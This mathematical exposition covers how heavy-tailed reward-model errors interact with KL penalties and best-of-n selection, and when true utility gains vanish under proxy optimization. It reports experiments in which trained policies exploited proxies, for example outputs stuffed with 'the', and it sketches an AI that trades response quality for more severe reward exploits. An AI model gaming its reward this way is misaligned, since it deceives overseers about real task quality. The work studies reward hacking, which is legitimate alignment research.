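Let V be a standard Gaussian, independent of X. If the error is lognormal, or Weibull with any shape below 1, then by Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues the true gain from keeping only outputs above a threshold goes to zero as the threshold rises. The gain falls very slowly when the Weibull shape is just below 1, because the tail is then nearly exponential.

Among outputs with proxy reward u, the density of V is proportional to exp(−v²/2) f(u − v), where f is the density of the error. When u is large, f(u − v) is close to f(u) exp(v h′(u)), where h′(u) is the slope of the error's tail surprisal. So V has a tilted Gaussian distribution with mean h′(u). (Statisticians call h the cumulative hazard, as Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, does, and its slope the hazard rate.)

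For an exponential error with scale 1, the slope is always 1, which is the ceiling on the true gain found earlier. For a Weibull error with shape θ, the slope at a score of u is θu^(θ−1). With shape ½, expected V is about 0.05 at a score of 100 and 0.005 at 10,000. With shape 0.9, it is still 0.57 at 100 and 0.36 at 10,000, and it falls to 0.09 only at a score of ten billion. A policy's share of this gain also depends on how often it produces high-scoring outputs. A policy that raises the proxy reward through only one output in a thousand gets almost none of the gain.

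### What a KL limit does control

A limit on KL divergence always limits the expected tail surprisal, E[h(X)] under the new policy. For any continuous X, h(X) has an exponential distribution with mean 1 under π0, because h(X) exceeds s exactly when X is in the top exp(−s) fraction of its distribution. Raising the mean of such a variable from 1 to m requires a KL divergence of at least m − 1 − ln m nats, as we saw for exponential errors. If the KL divergence is limited to 10 nats, the expected tail surprisal is therefore at most 13.6, whether X is Gaussian, lognormal or Pareto.

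What this implies for X itself depends on the form of h:

- For a Weibull error, h(X) is X^θ, so the budget limits E[X^θ].
- For a standard lognormal error, h(X) is close to (ln X)²/2 when X is large, so the budget limits roughly E[(ln X)²].
- For a Pareto error with index α, h(X) is α ln X, so the budget limits E[ln X].

When the error X has a heavy tail, a small KL divergence from π0 does not limit its mean, even if every moment of X is finite under π0. Suppose X has a Weibull distribution with shape ½ under π0, and a policy matches π0 except that one output in a million has an error just above 10^12. The square root of that error is about a million, so E[√X] rises by about 1. The KL divergence is also about 1 nat, but the mean of X rises by about a million. If the policy instead produces errors just above 10^18 once in a billion outputs, the KL divergence is still about 1 nat, and the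 mean rises by about a billion.

If h is convex instead, Jensen's inequality turns the limit on expected surprisal into a limit on the mean. For a Weibull error with shape 2 and a budget of 10 nats, E[X²] is at most 13.6, so E[X] is at most 3.7.

The expected surprisal also limits how often the policy can exceed a given t. By Markov's inequality, the probability is at most E[h(X)]/h(t). If the KL divergence is limited to a small value of k nats, the highest achievable probability is close to k/h(t) for large t, which falls very slowly if the tail is heavy. The rate is the same if the limit applies to the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For a power-law reference with index α, *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) gives a worst-case probability of k/(α ln t) under this limit.

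Those are the worst cases for one threshold at a time. Blanchet and Murthy show that every KL neighborhood of a reference distribution also contains a single distribution whose tail is at least a constant times 1/h(t)². If the reference is exponential, this tail decays like 1/t² and the variance is infinite. If it is Weibull with shape ½, the tail decays like 1/t and the mean is infinite. With shape 0.9 the tail decays like t^(−1.8), which still has a finite mean. But any power of h above 1 keeps the expected surprisal finite, so the 2 can be replaced with 1.1, which gives a tail like t^(−0.99) and an infinite mean.

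This is why Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2019), in *The joint impact of F-divergences and reference models*, call KL divergence inadequate even for "moderately heavy-tailed" references such as the lognormal. Rényi divergences, which penalize large probability ratios more heavily, are one alternative.

### A selector with bounded information and an unbounded mean

Zhang and colleagues give an example that needs no extreme threshold. Their procedure draws n independent Weibull variables with shape θ below 1, then selects the largest with probability ε and otherwise selects one at random. Mutual information measures how much the selected position depends on the draws. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their marginals.

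Before we see the draws, each position has probability 1/n of being the selected one. Once we see them, the position of the largest draw has probability [1 + ε(n − 1)]/n, and every other position has probability (1 − ε)/n. The ratios of new to old probability are 1 + ε(n − 1) and 1 − ε, so the mutual information is

{[1 + ε(n − 1)]/n} ln[1 + ε(n − 1)] + [(n − 1)/n](1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

Let ε = c/ln n for a constant c. When n is large, the first term is close to ε ln n = c, and the second is close to −ε, which goes to zero. The mutual information therefore tends to c.

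The mean of the selected draw is at least ε times the mean of the largest. Zhang and colleagues show that the mean of the largest grows like (ln n)^(1/θ). It grows at least this fast because all n draws stay below (ln n)^(1/θ) with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is less than 1/e, so the largest exceeds that level at least 63% of the time. Multiplying by ε shows that the mean of the selected draw grows at least like (ln n)^(1/θ − 1), which increases without bound when θ is below 1.

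For shape ½ and c = 1, the exact values are as follows.

| Number of draws n | Chance ε of taking the largest | Mutual information, in nats | Mean of the largest | Mean of the selected draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.5% | 0.59 | 57.7 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.2% | 0.74 | 209 | 17.0 |
| 10^9 | 4.8% | 0.81 | 455 | 23.9 |
| 10^100 | 0.4% | 0.97 | 53,287 | 233 |

A random draw has a mean of 2. For Gaussian draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues cite Russo and Zou's bound of σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information. The bound has the same form as the KL limit for a Gaussian reward. With exponential draws of mean 1, the selector's mean tends to 2 as n grows.

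The example corresponds to a policy that usually samples once from π0 but occasionally uses best-of-n. The KL divergence of its rewards from those of π0 can't exceed the mutual information between the selection and the draws, because a selection that ignored the draws would produce an ordinary sample from π0. With shape ½, using best-of-a-million on 7% of prompts raises the mean error from 2 to 17, while the KL divergence is at most 0.74 nats.

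## Does true gain vanish when errors follow a power law?

True gain can vanish when errors follow a power law, but it doesn't have to. Some policies combine an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no true gain. Others score just as well on the same objective but have true utility well above or well below that of π0, so the objective doesn't determine which of these outcomes occurs.

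### What Corollary 1 proves

Kwa and colleagues show in their Corollary 1 that if true utility V is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose expected proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence from π0 goes to zero. The expected V of these policies approaches a value no higher than under π0.

The proof gets its policies by applying Theorem 3 to U, which works because U is heavy-tailed. Since V is light-tailed, Theorem 2 then limits how much those policies can raise true utility. If V is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, for example, the true gain at k nats is at most √(2k). With a threshold of 10,000, raising a Pareto reward by about 15 took 0.02 nats, so that policy's true gain is at most 0.2. With a threshold of a million, the divergence is 0.0003 nats and the limit is 0.024. The limit holds for every policy within k nats of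 π0, so V and X don't have to be independent.

The words "no higher than" matter if V has a light upper tail but a heavy lower one, because expected V can then fall a long way with almost no KL divergence. If both tails of V are light, the true gain tends to zero.

### Other policies with unlimited proxy reward

For a Pareto error, the penalized objective has no maximum at any β, so no optimal policy exists. The corollary describes one family of policies, and it is easy to construct another.

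Let V be a standard Gaussian, independent of X, and let the budget be 1 nat. A policy can use 0.98 nats to tilt V upward, which raises its mean by 1.4, and the remaining 0.02 nats to produce rare extreme errors. The two divergences add because V and X stay independent. By the construction in Theorem 1, 0.02 nats is enough to raise the mean error by any amount, so the proxy reward can be made arbitrarily large while the true gain is 1.4. If the policy tilts V downward instead, the proxy reward can still be made arbitrarily large, but true utility falls by 1.4.

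With this budget, the true gain can therefore be anything between −√2 and √2, however large the proxy reward is. With a fixed penalty even those limits disappear, because a large enough error can outweigh the penalty for any shift in V.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the low-divergence policies are only "one family of high-performing policies" and that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training. They think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both go to infinity, which might allow V to go to infinity too.

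### A Pareto error with a cap

We can see where optimization leads by capping the error, so that an optimal policy exists, and then raising the cap. Let the error X have a Pareto distribution with index 3, so that P(X > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, and remove all values above 10,000, which have only a trillionth of the probability. Let V again be an independent standard Gaussian. Every MGF is now finite, the optimal policy is a tilt for every β and every budget, and the true gain is exactly λ.

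At β = 1, the tilt makes the error density proportional to exp(x)/x⁴. Nearly all of the probability lies within a few units of the cap. The mean error is 9,999, while the true gain is 1. The KL divergence is 35.2 nats, of which V accounts for only 0.5.

With a budget of 1 nat, solving for λ numerically gives about 0.0026, or a β of about 380. Around 4% of outputs have an error near the cap, which raises the mean error by 393. The true gain is 0.0026, because less than four millionths of a nat goes to V. If the whole nat had been used on V, the gain would have been 1.4.

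The next table shows the optimal policy for other budgets with the same cap.

| KL budget, in nats | Outputs with errors near the cap | Rise in mean error | True gain | True gain with a perfect reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 9 | 0.0023 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4% | 393 | 0.0026 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 37% | 3,580 | 0.0029 | 4.47 |
| 35.2 | almost all | 9,997 | 1 | 8.4 |
| 50 | almost all | 9,998 | 5.2 | 10 |

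Between 0.02 and 10 nats, the true gain hardly changes because the policy uses almost all of the additional divergence to produce near-cap errors more often. The gain reaches 0.1 only at about 32 nats, when nearly every output already has an error near the cap. Beyond that point, the error can increase little further, so most additional nats go toward increasing V. With a capped power-law error, the policy therefore uses a fixed amount of divergence, 30-odd nats, before true utility improves much.

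### What happens as the cap rises

Whether the true gain vanishes as we raise the cap depends on whether we fix the penalty or the budget. The table compares the two cases for the same V and Pareto index.

| Cap C | KL at β = 1, in nats | True gain at β = 1 | True gain at 1 nat | 3 ln C / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.7 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 26.0 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 35.2 | 1 | 0.0026 | 0.0028 |
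| 1,000,000 | 53.7 | 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

At a fixed β, raising the cap doesn't change the true gain, as with any independent error. It only increases the KL divergence, by about 4 nats each time the cap is multiplied by e.

At a fixed budget the gain shrinks in proportion to ln C / C. To derive this for a Pareto index α, note that errors near the cap have a probability of roughly C^(−α) under π0. The tilt multiplies it by about exp(λC), giving

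exp(λC − α ln C)

If the exponent is large and positive, almost all outputs have errors near the cap. The KL divergence is then roughly α ln C, which exceeds any fixed budget once C is large enough. If the exponent is large and negative, near-cap errors are negligible and the policy uses almost none of its budget. To use exactly k nats, λC must therefore be close to α ln C. A more careful calculation gives

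λ ≈ [α ln C + ln(k/α)] / C

For small λ, the true gain is about λσ_V², where σ_V is the standard deviation of V. The budget k appears only inside a logarithm, which is why raising it from 0.02 nats to 10 changed the gain so little. For other heavy tails, the same argument gives a gain of about σ_V² h(C)/C. With a Weibull error of shape ½, for example, the gain falls like 1/√C.

Dey and Juneja showed that if we instead hold the expected proxy reward fixed, λ and the KL divergence go to zero as the cap rises. The true gain then goes to zero too. Corollary 1 describes a similar situation, except that the expected proxy reward also grows.

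Kruse and colleagues object to truncating heavy-tailed models in risk analysis because the truncation level is always somewhat arbitrary. In this example, the level doesn't affect the true gain at a fixed β, but at a fixed budget of 1 nat, raising the cap from 100 to 10,000 reduces the gain by a factor of almost 50.

The fixed-penalty column partly supports Kwa and colleagues' guess about training. The reward and the KL divergence both go to infinity as the cap rises, but the gain in true utility stays at 1.

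The gain is as high as 1 because the policy at β = 1 concentrates on outputs whose errors are near the cap of 10,000, and among those it favors outputs with higher V. An output that scores 10,001 must have a V of at least 1, and expected V at that score is about 1.5. Well below the cap, a high score is only weak evidence of a high V when errors follow a power law. Among outputs that score 1,000, expected V is only about 0.004. Best-of-n would need about five quadrillion draws to reach the same KL divergence as the policy at β = 1. The result also requires V and X to be independent among the outputs with errors near the cap, which are so rare under π0 that nobody could check this by sampling.

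### Reasons to expect little true gain

If training caps the KL divergence, or keeps adjusting β to hit a target, then expected V has an upper limit. Kwa and colleagues think the true gain will probably be close to zero in this case. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how severe each exploit is. To raise the expected proxy reward without increasing the KL divergence, it makes the exploits more severe and compensates by reducing either their frequency or the quality of its responses. Once the proxy reward is large, reducing quality lowers the expected proxy reward far less than reducing frequency does.

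The capped example shows this trade-off. With a cap of 10,000 and a budget of 1 nat, splitting the nat equally between V and X gives a true gain of 1 and raises the mean error by about 202. Moving V's half to X raises the mean error by another 191 and eliminates nearly all of the true gain. Optimizing U alone strongly favors this move.

But the argument holds only if exploits have a maximum severity. Without one, a policy can keep half of the budget on V and double its mean error by slightly more than doubling the severity of its exploits, so it never has to give up quality. The true gain goes to zero only if errors have a maximum size and training gets close to the best policy available at that size. The first condition is reasonable for real reward models, but the second is an assumption about training that doesn't follow from the objective alone.

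Kwa and colleagues also consider maximizing σ(E[U]) minus the KL divergence, where σ is a bounded function such as a sigmoid. The conclusion does follow for this objective, because a policy can bring σ(E[U]) close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence, so every near-optimal policy must have a small divergence. If a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible value, its divergence is at most 0.01 nats, and the mean of a standard Gaussian V can rise by at most 0.14. This objective is unusual, though, in applying the bounded function to the average reward. Applying it to the reward of each output would make the reward bounded and therefore light-tailed, which Kwa and colleagues list as a way to prevent the problem.

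Their remaining argument is that extreme optimization of an imperfect proxy can reduce utility when X and V compete, for instance for limited resources. This argument relies on dependence between the error and true utility, so it would also apply to light-tailed errors.

### When large errors go with low utility

Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze an example in which V is exponential with mean 1 and the error has a power-law tail. They draw the error conditionally on V so that large errors tend to come with small values of V. As selection becomes stricter, V goes to zero and the error goes to infinity.

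Bayes' rule gives the strength of the link. If we choose parameters that give the error the same Pareto distribution as before, expected V among outputs with an error of x is 2/x³. An error of 10 therefore implies an expected V of 0.002. For a general index α the formula is 2/x^α, so V falls faster when the tail is lighter. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out this effect, which is the reverse of what happens with independent errors.

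If this dependent error is capped at 10,000 and β = 2, almost every output has a V near zero and the true gain is −1. An independent error with the same distribution would leave a true gain of 1, because the tilt doubles the mean of an exponential V.

With a budget of 1 nat, the true gain is about −0.04, because the 4% of outputs with near-cap errors have almost no utility. Corollary 1 still holds for the uncapped error, since the loss disappears as the KL divergence goes to zero. Away from that limit, the gain at fixed β stays unchanged only under independence.

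### Two training experiments

Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO, using a reward model's score as true utility. The proxy reward was this score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training code adjusted the penalty to move the KL divergence toward a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the outputs were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later completions contained a very high number of instances of "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion.

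The experiment shows that ordinary training can find extreme errors when someone builds them into the reward. It doesn't test independent errors, because text full of "the" is bad, so the error is related to quality. The resulting policy also looks different from those in the proof of Theorem 1, which leave nearly all outputs unchanged. Kwa and colleagues caution that the result depends on the settings and that clipping the rewards would prevent it.

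Zhang and colleagues instead fixed β at 1 and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO. They made the proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They measured progress with a stronger reward model. As the policy moved away from π0, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the score from the stronger model rose and then collapsed.

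If the errors were independent of V and training reached the optimum, a fixed β would have given a positive true gain. The collapse therefore suggests that at least one of these conditions failed. It is weaker evidence about the effect of heavy tails, because ordinary over-optimization with too weak a penalty could cause the same collapse. Raising scores to the 8th power doesn't change which outputs score highest, but it turns a score of 3 into 6,561, so the penalty at β = 1 becomes far weaker relative to the reward. The transformed rewards also don't follow a power law. If the original scores have Gaussian tails, their 8th powers have a tail like that of a Weibull variable with shape ¼.

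### When true utility is heavy-tailed too

Corollary 1 requires V to be light-tailed. If V has a heavy upper tail, the construction that inflates the error can inflate true utility with as little KL divergence. If V has a heavy lower tail, Breuer and Csiszár's result for infinite MGFs applies in the other direction, and expected V can fall without limit.

Suppose the size of V follows the Pareto distribution with index 3 and its sign is random. A policy that produces outputs with V below −10,000 one time in a thousand lowers expected V by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. A policy that produces outputs with V above 10,000 equally often raises expected V by 15 with the same divergence. Either policy can also produce errors above a million once in ten thousand outputs, which adds 150 to the proxy reward and another 0.003 nats to the divergence. So a small KL divergence and a high proxy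 reward do not determine the size or sign of the change in true utility.

Caps again make the optimum well defined, but the answer is extremely sensitive to them. Suppose V and X are independent, positive Pareto variables, each with index 3, and the budget is 1 nat.

- If both have a cap of 10,000, they share the budget equally and the true gain is about 200.
- If we double the cap on the error, almost all of the budget goes to X and the true gain is less than 0.01.
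- If we double the cap on V instead, the true gain is about 730.

At a fixed β = 1, V ends up within a few units of its own cap regardless of the cap on the error, so the true gain is very large in all three cases.

Selection above a threshold needs no caps. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the case where both the goal and the error follow power laws. If the error's tail is sufficiently thinner than the goal's, the proxy is an excellent guide to the goal and gets better with more optimization. If the error's tail is much thicker, further optimization becomes counterproductive. In a numerical example, this happened only when selecting roughly the top one in four million.

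The true gain vanishes only if the error's tail is heavier than the true value's by a large enough margin. Let the true value V and the error X be independent with Pareto indices a and α, where a is larger, so the error has the heavier tail. Among outputs scoring above a high threshold t, a fraction of about t^(α−a) score that high because of V. Those outputs have a V of about t or more, so they contribute roughly t^(1+α−a) to the average V. This contribution goes to zero only if a is greater than α + 1. With α = 3 and a = 5, the true gain vanishes as the threshold rises. With α = 3 and a = 3.5, it grows like √t, even though errors cause almost all of the high scores. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues includes the same margin, since it requires t^p P(V > t)/P(X > t) to go to zero for some p above 1.

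Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with independent errors X. V was either Gaussian or Student t with 10 degrees of freedom, and it had twice the standard deviation of X. The errors were lognormal or Student t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom. In five of the six combinations, V rose at first and began to decline at an n of around 100 to 1,000, or a KL divergence of about 3.6 to 5.9 nats. When V was t-distributed and the error was Student t with 5 degrees of freedom, V peaked much later, at an n of around 100,000. With a Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, V never rose significantly.

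## Why do light tails give many small deviations and heavy tails one big jump?

What we can infer about V from a high score V + X depends on how large sums usually arise. When tails are light, the terms usually share the excess, but when tails are heavy, one term usually supplies nearly all of it. This difference also explains why the exponential tilt is optimal under a KL penalty when tails are light, and why optimization relies on rare extreme rewards instead when tails are heavy.

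### Two variables with a large sum

Take two independent draws from the same distribution and suppose that their sum exceeds some large t. This happens, for example, if one draw exceeds v and the other exceeds t − v. Because the draws are independent, their surprisals add up to

h(v) + h(t − v)

and the most likely split is roughly the one that makes this total smallest. If h is convex, the minimum is at v = t/2. If h is concave, the minimum is at the ends, where one draw supplies everything. The table gives the surprisal of each split, in nats, for t = 100.

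| Distribution | Both draws above 50 | One given draw above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 2,510 | 5,006 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Weibull, shape ½ | 14.1 | 10 |
| Pareto, index 3 | 23.5 | 13.8 |

If two exponential draws sum to t, all splits of t between them are equally likely. The joint density of drawing v and then t − v is exp(−v) exp(−(t − v)) = exp(−t), which does not depend on v, so the first draw is uniform between 0 and t.

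*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2015) turns this argument into limit theorems, using the density f instead of h. Under a mild extra condition, each draw's share of the sum tends to 1/2 if ln f is eventually concave. If ln f is eventually convex, one draw's share tends to 1 and the other's to 0.

A light-tailed distribution can also give one big jump. Lehtomaa's example is a density proportional to exp(−x − √x). The factor exp(−x) contributes the same exp(−t) to every way of splitting a sum t between the draws, so it cancels and leaves the same distribution over splits as exp(−√x). Exponential tilting never changes how independent draws share a given sum.

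### Many light-tailed draws

Now draw n rewards from π0 and ask how likely they are to average at least a, where a is above their mean. Cramér's theorem says that

−(1/n) ln P(average ≥ a) → I(a)

where I(a) is the maximum of λa − ln M(λ) over λ ≥ 0. Cerf and Petit (2010), in *A short proof of Cramér's theorem in R*, prove this with no assumption about moments. Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, writes I(a) as the smallest KL divergence from π0 of any distribution with a mean of at least a. The KL divergence that a policy needs for a given expected reward is therefore the surprisal, per draw, of a batch from π0 that reaches this average by luck. For example, 100 standard Gaussian draws average at least 1 with a surprisal of 53.2 nats, or 0.53 per draw, and the limit is 0.5.

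Yu's proof uses only properties of KL divergence. Suppose we keep only batches of n draws that average at least a. The KL divergence of the kept batches from ordinary ones equals the surprisal of a batch averaging at least a. It is also at least the sum of the divergences of the individual draws. By symmetry, every draw in a kept batch has the same distribution, with a mean of at least a. Each draw therefore contributes at least I(a), so the surprisal is at least nI(a).

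For the other direction, take any distribution Q with a mean above a. A batch of n independent draws from Q has a divergence of n KL(Q‖π0) from a batch of n draws from π0. When n is large, the average of the batch from Q is almost always above a. The surprisal per draw therefore can't stay above KL(Q‖π0) as n grows.

The Gibbs conditioning principle describes the draws in the kept batches. In its simplest form, which *Light tails* (2013) states, the distribution of one draw tends to the exponential tilt with mean a. The same argument proves it when such a tilt exists. Write Q_n for the distribution of one draw in a kept batch and π_λ for the tilt with mean a. Since the mean of Q_n is at least a,

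KL(Q_n‖π0) ≥ KL(Q_n‖π_λ) + I(a)

The left-hand side is at most the surprisal per draw, which tends to I(a), so KL(Q_n‖π_λ) tends to zero. The ideal result of KL-regularized training therefore matches the distribution of π0's own outputs in large batches that happen to average a high reward.

If n exponential draws sum to s, each draw has density proportional to (1 − x/s)^(n−2), which is uniform for n = 2. With s = na and n large, this approaches an exponential density with mean a, which is the original density tilted to have mean a. No single draw dominates the sum. If 1,000 exponential draws average 11, they total 11,000, and the largest averages about 82.

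When tails are lighter than exponential, the draws become more alike as their average grows. *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (2016) studies averages that grow with n and finds that all the draws then behave the same way. If standard Gaussian draws average a, each has mean a and a standard deviation just below 1, so the relative differences between them vanish as a grows. Exponential draws stay spread out because their standard deviation grows with a.

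The principle also relies on each draw being a small part of the total. *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025) notes that, for Gaussian variables with different variances, the principle holds if the sum of the variances is infinite and fails if it is finite. If the variances are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, fixing the sum of all the variables halves the variance of the first, whereas a tilt would leave it at 1.

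### One big jump

For a heavy-tailed reward, M(λ) is infinite at every positive λ, so the maximum in Cramér's theorem is at λ = 0 and I(a) is zero for every a. The theorem then implies only that the probability of a high average falls more slowly than exponentially in n.

Subexponential variables allow a much sharper statement. The definition says that P(X₁ + X₂ > x) is about twice P(X₁ > x) when x is large, and the same pattern holds for n draws:

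P(X₁ + … + X_n > x) ≈ n P(X₁ > x)

The probability that the largest draw exceeds x is also about n P(X₁ > x). A sum above x therefore almost always contains a single draw above x. *Convolutions of long-tailed and subexponential distributions* (Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, 2008) calls this the "principle of a single big jump".

The approximation holds for any fixed n as x grows. Denisov, Dieker and Shneer (2008), in *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality*, work out how large x must be when n grows too. They explain that the factor n arises because the jump can happen at any of the n draws. The level x must be high enough that many moderate draws are unlikely to add up to it. The tail must also be nearly flat around x, so that ordinary fluctuations in the other draws hardly change the size of the jump needed.

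For a Weibull variable, flatness is the stricter condition. If n draws must have an average excess of a, then x is about na, while the ordinary fluctuations of their sum are about √n. Shifting the threshold na by √n leaves P(X > na) almost unchanged only if the shape is below ½. For shapes from ½ up to 1, one draw still supplies nearly all of the excess, but n P(X > na) underestimates the probability of reaching the required total because fluctuations in the other draws noticeably increase that probability.

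Many small deviations can also add up to a moderately high sum when the draws follow a power law. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (Berger, Birkner and Yuan, 2023) describes where one big jump takes over. For a tail index β above 2 and standard deviation σ, this happens when the sum of n draws exceeds its mean by about σ√((β − 2) n ln n). Below that level, all the draws contribute and the Gaussian approximation gives the probability.

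For the Pareto variable with index 3, the Gaussian and one-jump estimates are equal at an excess of about 80 for 1,000 draws (0.08 per draw) and about 3,500 for a million (0.0035 per draw). This crossover per draw shrinks as the batch grows, so any fixed excess per draw requires a big jump once the batch is large enough.

Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009) show in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* that when the sum of n heavy-tailed draws exceeds a sufficiently high x, the largest draw behaves like a single draw known to exceed x and is equally likely to be in any position. The other n − 1 draws jointly behave like ordinary independent draws. Under Gibbs conditioning, by contrast, the distribution of every draw changes.

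All of this assumes independent draws. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how dependent the draws can be before the principle fails. It fails if all the draws are equal, because then none is larger than the others.

### From batches to policies

Suppose we require N draws from π0 to average m above normal. If the reward is subexponential, one draw supplies about Nm. The surprisal of the batch is then about h(Nm) − ln N, because any of the N draws can be the large one. Per draw, this is less than

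h(Nm)/N

which tends to zero because h(t)/t does. A draw chosen at random from such a batch is extreme with probability 1/N and ordinary otherwise. That is the policy in Theorem 1, with t = Nm and an extra expected reward of m. By Yu's argument, its KL divergence is at most the surprisal per draw.

For the average of 1,000 Pareto draws with index 3 to rise by m = 10, their total must rise from about 1,500 to 11,500. The probability that at least one draw produces a jump of 10,000 is about one in a billion. The negative log of that probability is 20.7 nats, or about 0.02 nats per draw, which agrees with the KL divergence calculated earlier for a threshold of 10,000. For exponential draws with mean 1, the same rise in the average requires 7.6 nats per draw.

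If the reward is capped, one jump may not be enough. *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs* (2022) shows that, with truncated heavy tails, a large sum usually comes from the smallest number of big terms that can produce it. With a cap of 10,000, for instance, 1,000 draws need three big jumps to average 25 above normal, because the total excess is 25,000.

If N grows while the cap stays fixed, the number of jumps grows in proportion to N. The cap bounds the reward, so Gibbs conditioning applies again, and the tilted distribution itself includes the jumps. For example, raising the mean of the capped Pareto error in the previous section by 393, with a cap of 10,000, put about 4% of outputs (393/10,000) near the cap.

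The two patterns can also occur in the same batch. One example is the earlier light-tailed error with a density proportional to exp(−x)/x³ for x above 1. Tilting doesn't change the distribution of the draws given their sum, so that distribution is the same as if their density were proportional to 1/x³. This density is the tilt at the critical coefficient and has a mean of 2. If a large batch of N draws averages 12, nearly all of them look like draws from the critical tilt, and one draw supplies the remaining 10N. This is why no policy attains the highest expected reward under a large KL budget for this error.

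### Selecting outputs above a threshold

Selecting outputs for which V + X is at least t is another two-variable problem, except that V and X have different distributions. If they are independent, selection multiplies the density of V at v by a factor proportional to

P(X > t − v) / P(X > t)

For an exponential error with scale s, this factor is exp(v/s) for every v below t, so selection tilts V by a fixed amount, which is why the true gain has a ceiling. For a Gaussian error, the factor grows without limit at every positive v as t rises. For a lognormal or Pareto error, it tends to 1 at every fixed v as t rises, so in the limit selection leaves V unchanged.

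Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem for each side of this boundary. Both require V and X to be independent and V to have a finite mean.

- **Theorem 6 (light tails).** If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero and V has no upper bound, then E[V | V + X ≥ t] tends to infinity.
- **Theorem 5 (heavy tails).** If X is subexponential and t^p P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero for some p above 1, then E[V | V + X ≥ t] tends to E[V].

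The condition in Theorem 6 is slightly stronger than requiring the tail to be lighter than every exponential, because it also excludes tails that fall in sudden steps separated by flat stretches. Like the second proof of Theorem 4, the proof compares outputs with V below c to outputs with V above c + 1, but it raises the threshold t instead of λ.

The proof of Theorem 5 takes more work. The reweighting factor tends to 1 at each fixed v, but large values of V could still affect the average, because the factor there can be enormous. Kwa and colleagues therefore choose a width w(t) that goes to infinity slowly enough for P(X > t ± w(t)) to remain close to P(X > t). Its existence follows from a lemma in the textbook *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* by Foss, Korshunov and Zachary. The width divides the values of V into four regions:

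- **V below −w(t).** Such values are rare under π0 and need an even larger error to pass the threshold, so they contribute almost nothing.
- **V between −w(t) and w(t).** The error's tail is nearly flat over this range, so selection hardly changes the relative probabilities. Almost all selected outputs are here.
- **V between w(t) and t − w(t).** Both V and X must be fairly large. For subexponential errors this is much less likely than one big error, and V's lighter tail makes it rarer still. The probability falls fast enough to outweigh values of V as large as t.
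- **V above t − w(t).** Here V passes the threshold almost unaided. The condition with p above 1 makes such outputs rare enough that their large values of V don't affect the average.

Without the condition on p, the last region can dominate expected V, as it did in the earlier example with Pareto indices 3 and 3.5.

Theorem 1 assumes neither a subexponential tail nor independence because it only establishes that a suitable policy exists. We can prove this by choosing convenient thresholds, without knowing V. Theorem 5 describes what one particular method selects at every high threshold, so to prove it we have to rule out every other common way of scoring that high.

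The conclusion of Theorem 5 can fail when a heavy tail is irregular. Suppose the error X is always a power of two, with P(X ≥ 2^k) = 8^(−k), and V is an independent standard Gaussian. X is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, so Theorem 1 applies. But its tail drops by a factor of eight at each power of two, so it isn't subexponential. At a threshold of 2^k + 1, an error of exactly 2^k is seven times as likely as any larger error, and an output with that error passes only if V is at least 1. Expected V among the selected outputs is therefore about 0.80, however large k is.

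Independence matters because it means that outputs with extreme errors have the same distribution of V as other outputs. If extreme errors occurred only in outputs with one particular V, such as −5 or 5, selection at high thresholds would drive expected V to that value. Theorem 1 would still hold.

When the assumptions of Theorem 5 hold, we can estimate the true gain of the policy in Theorem 1 much more precisely than from its KL divergence alone. For the Pareto error with a threshold of 10,000 and a standard Gaussian V, the KL divergence limited the true gain to 0.2. With independent errors, the expected V among outputs above the threshold is about 0.0003, and the policy produces such an output one time in a thousand, so its true gain is about 0.0000003.

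## When does tilting put most of the probability on a few outputs?

If we tilt a finite sample of outputs from π0 strongly enough, a few of them usually end up with nearly all of the probability, even when the reward has a light tail. Suppose we draw n outputs with rewards U₁, …, U_n and give output i the weight

w_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_j exp(λU_j)

The denominator is a sum of n independent terms, so one large term can make up most of it too. If the reward is Gaussian, exp(λU) is lognormal and therefore heavy-tailed. How large λ must be for a few terms to make up most of the sum depends on n and the reward's tail.

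### The random energy model

These are the Boltzmann weights of physics, with minus the reward as the energy and β as the temperature. (Physicists usually write β for the inverse temperature, which is λ here.) Derrida introduced the random energy model in 1980. *Theory and Experiments for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles* (2021) calls it an extreme simplification of a spin glass, a magnet with disordered interactions between its atoms. The model has N spins that each point up or down, so there are 2^N configurations. Derrida drew each configuration's energy independently from a Gaussian with variance proportional to N, whereas in a realistic magnet similar configurations have similar energies.

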